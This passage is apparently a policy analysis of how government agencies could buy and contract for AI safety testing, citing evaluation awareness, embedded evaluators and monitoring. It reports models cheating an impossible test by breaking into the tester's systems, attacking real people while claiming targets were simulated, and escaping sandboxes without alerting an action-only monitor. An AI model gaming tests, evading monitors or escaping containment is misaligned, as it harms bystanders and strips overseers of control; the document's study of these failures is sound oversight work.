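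The 96% figure comes from a single test, and a model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaves well only when it suspects a test. Using tools that read the model's internal states, Anthropic's audit connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

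A model may behave worse if it thinks nothing is real. During an AISI cyber evaluation in July, an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

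A contract should therefore count a failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which is close to what Järviniemi and colleagues recommend. Otherwise a vendor could excuse almost any bad result by saying the model knew it was a test. A pass deserves less weight, at least until the vendor shows how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

Models can also cheat on a test without the vendor's help. In one AISI cyber evaluation, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model tried to cheat by getting into AISI's testing systems, and ran code on an outside internet service to do it. It did no damage, but a small testing firm might not have noticed the attempt. Testers therefore need good security of their own, which raises the price of a test.

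Test awareness is less of a problem for ordinary accuracy tests. A model can't read a breast scan correctly just by knowing that it is being graded, though it might deliberately do worse or take more care than usual. VA can probably still learn a lot by testing software on its own patients' scans. Pass marks are weakest as evidence of how a model chooses to behave when it could do harm.

Monitoring models in use avoids part of the problem because the situations are real, but it is also getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing down any steps, competition problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Monitors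 that read a model's reasoning therefore have less to read.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI had switched off the model's usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that took the most complicated actions.

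GSA's clause gives agencies a summary of an agent's recorded actions, which is similar to the information AISI's monitor received. An agency that relies on such summaries may therefore need other protection too, such as strict limits on which systems the agent can reach.

### When AI does more of the testing

AI can already do safety reviews on a scale that would be impractical for people. After four incidents in which Claude got into real companies' systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At five minutes per transcript, reading the flagged transcripts would have taken about 380 people a full year.

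If AI makes tests cheaper, agencies could get much more testing while assurance firms earn less. Suppose an agency spends $1 million a year on 20 tests at $50,000 each. If the price falls to $5,000, the same 20 tests cost $100,000. The agency would have to buy more than 200 tests a year for the market to grow beyond $1 million.

Frequent updates could create the extra orders. If the price of a test fell from $50,000 to $5,000, an agency that had tested a chatbot once a year could test it quarterly for $20,000 a year or monthly for $60,000 a year. Assurance firms' income from that agency would fall 60% with quarterly tests and rise 20% with monthly tests. As tests get cheaper, a contract term that requires a test after every update supports the market more than one that requires a test before award.

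Some tests won't get ten times cheaper. If $10,000 of a $50,000 test pays for doctors to judge a model's answers, the price can't fall below $10,000 even if everything else is free. Agencies might then buy tests that software can score cheaply and neglect the questions that need a doctor. Testing firms would also pay part of the remaining money to AI companies to run the models that do the testing.

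Buyers should also ask which model does the checking. Anthropic had Claude review Claude's transcripts, so a weakness that both copies share could go unnoticed. A tester could reduce this risk by using another developer's model for some of the checking.

Automated searches can also miss incidents for the more ordinary reason that they don't cover every relevant transcript. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while gathering material to share with METR, so the outside review was useful before METR had reached any conclusion.

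The incidents also had a human cause. The same outside partner built all four evaluations, and a configuration error connected Claude to the open internet when it was supposed to be in a simulation. A government that requires more testing of capable models should set security standards for the testers too.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, which gives the evaluators far more access than any known government contract does. The table shows who is known to be paying.

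| Evaluator | Company | Work | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, with "employee-like" access | Unclear |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), then test its monitors | Unclear |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Look for attempts by models to undermine their developers' control | Unclear |
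| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's own alignment tests | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study models' internal workings during training | Unclear, though Mowshowitz says it looks a lot like contract work |

There is no sign that a government contract required any of this, and Mowshowitz writes that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo traces the programs to promises that company leaders made in September. Anthropic also points to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. The government therefore had some influence, but through a pledge rather than a contract.

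Anthropic's arrangement appears to be the deeper one. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, and OpenAI approves both the staff and any request for more access. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

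Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

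Evaluators inside a company can learn a lot that they can't publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to say that the redactions mattered. METR's terms have improved since the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review altogether, though it made no redactions.

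OpenAI's terms have similar limits. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. The complaint about ties resembles the older problem of assessors who depend on the companies they assess, and refusing payment solves only part of that problem. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors.

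### Severe-risk tests as a condition of sale

A government contract could make that access harder to withdraw. In the US, OMB's short-lived 2024 purchasing memo included a much milder term on severe risks, which encouraged agencies to ask for tests on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

Courtney wants red-teaming to be mandatory in every military AI program, which would pay for much more testing against enemy attacks. That testing wouldn't necessarily cover the risk that a model works against its own users, which Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* addresses. Under its proposal, a developer makes specific safety claims and outsiders try to verify or disprove them. At OpenAI, for example, Apollo will examine the claim that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

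An agency could turn the principles Apollo wrote for developers and evaluators into a contract term. The term would require the developer to keep an outside evaluator for as long as the agency used the model, and to give the agency the full report in confidence. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get Transluce's unredacted findings, which is a precedent for sharing the full report this way. Anthropic's reason for redacting evidence, that it could help competitors, would be much weaker if the only extra readers were officials with security clearances.

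A developer could refuse to give access to its training runs, since federal sales are too small a part of the leading developers' revenue to persuade them. A developer that already has evaluators might agree to share their reports, but that would create little additional demand.

Agencies may also be the wrong buyers. Many buy models through resellers, who can't promise anything about a developer's training runs. Agencies would also need CAISI (AISI's American counterpart) or another expert body to interpret a report on hidden goals. A purchasing term can't bind a developer that doesn't sell to the government, whereas a law could cover every company that trains a sufficiently capable model.

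Some officials would object to the term's purpose, since Hegseth's January memo puts speed ahead of alignment. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't in a statute, so Congress would probably have to write the term into law to prevent the board from waiving it.

Congress has at least asked the Pentagon to study the subject. Section 1535 of the 2026 defense act creates a committee of senior officials to examine advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. According to ARI, the committee must also develop strategies for adopting such AI that account for the risks, and report to Congress by the beginning of 2027. The committee could recommend trying the term in one classified agreement, where the Pentagon already has cleared staff to read the report and the developer has few other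 customers for the work.
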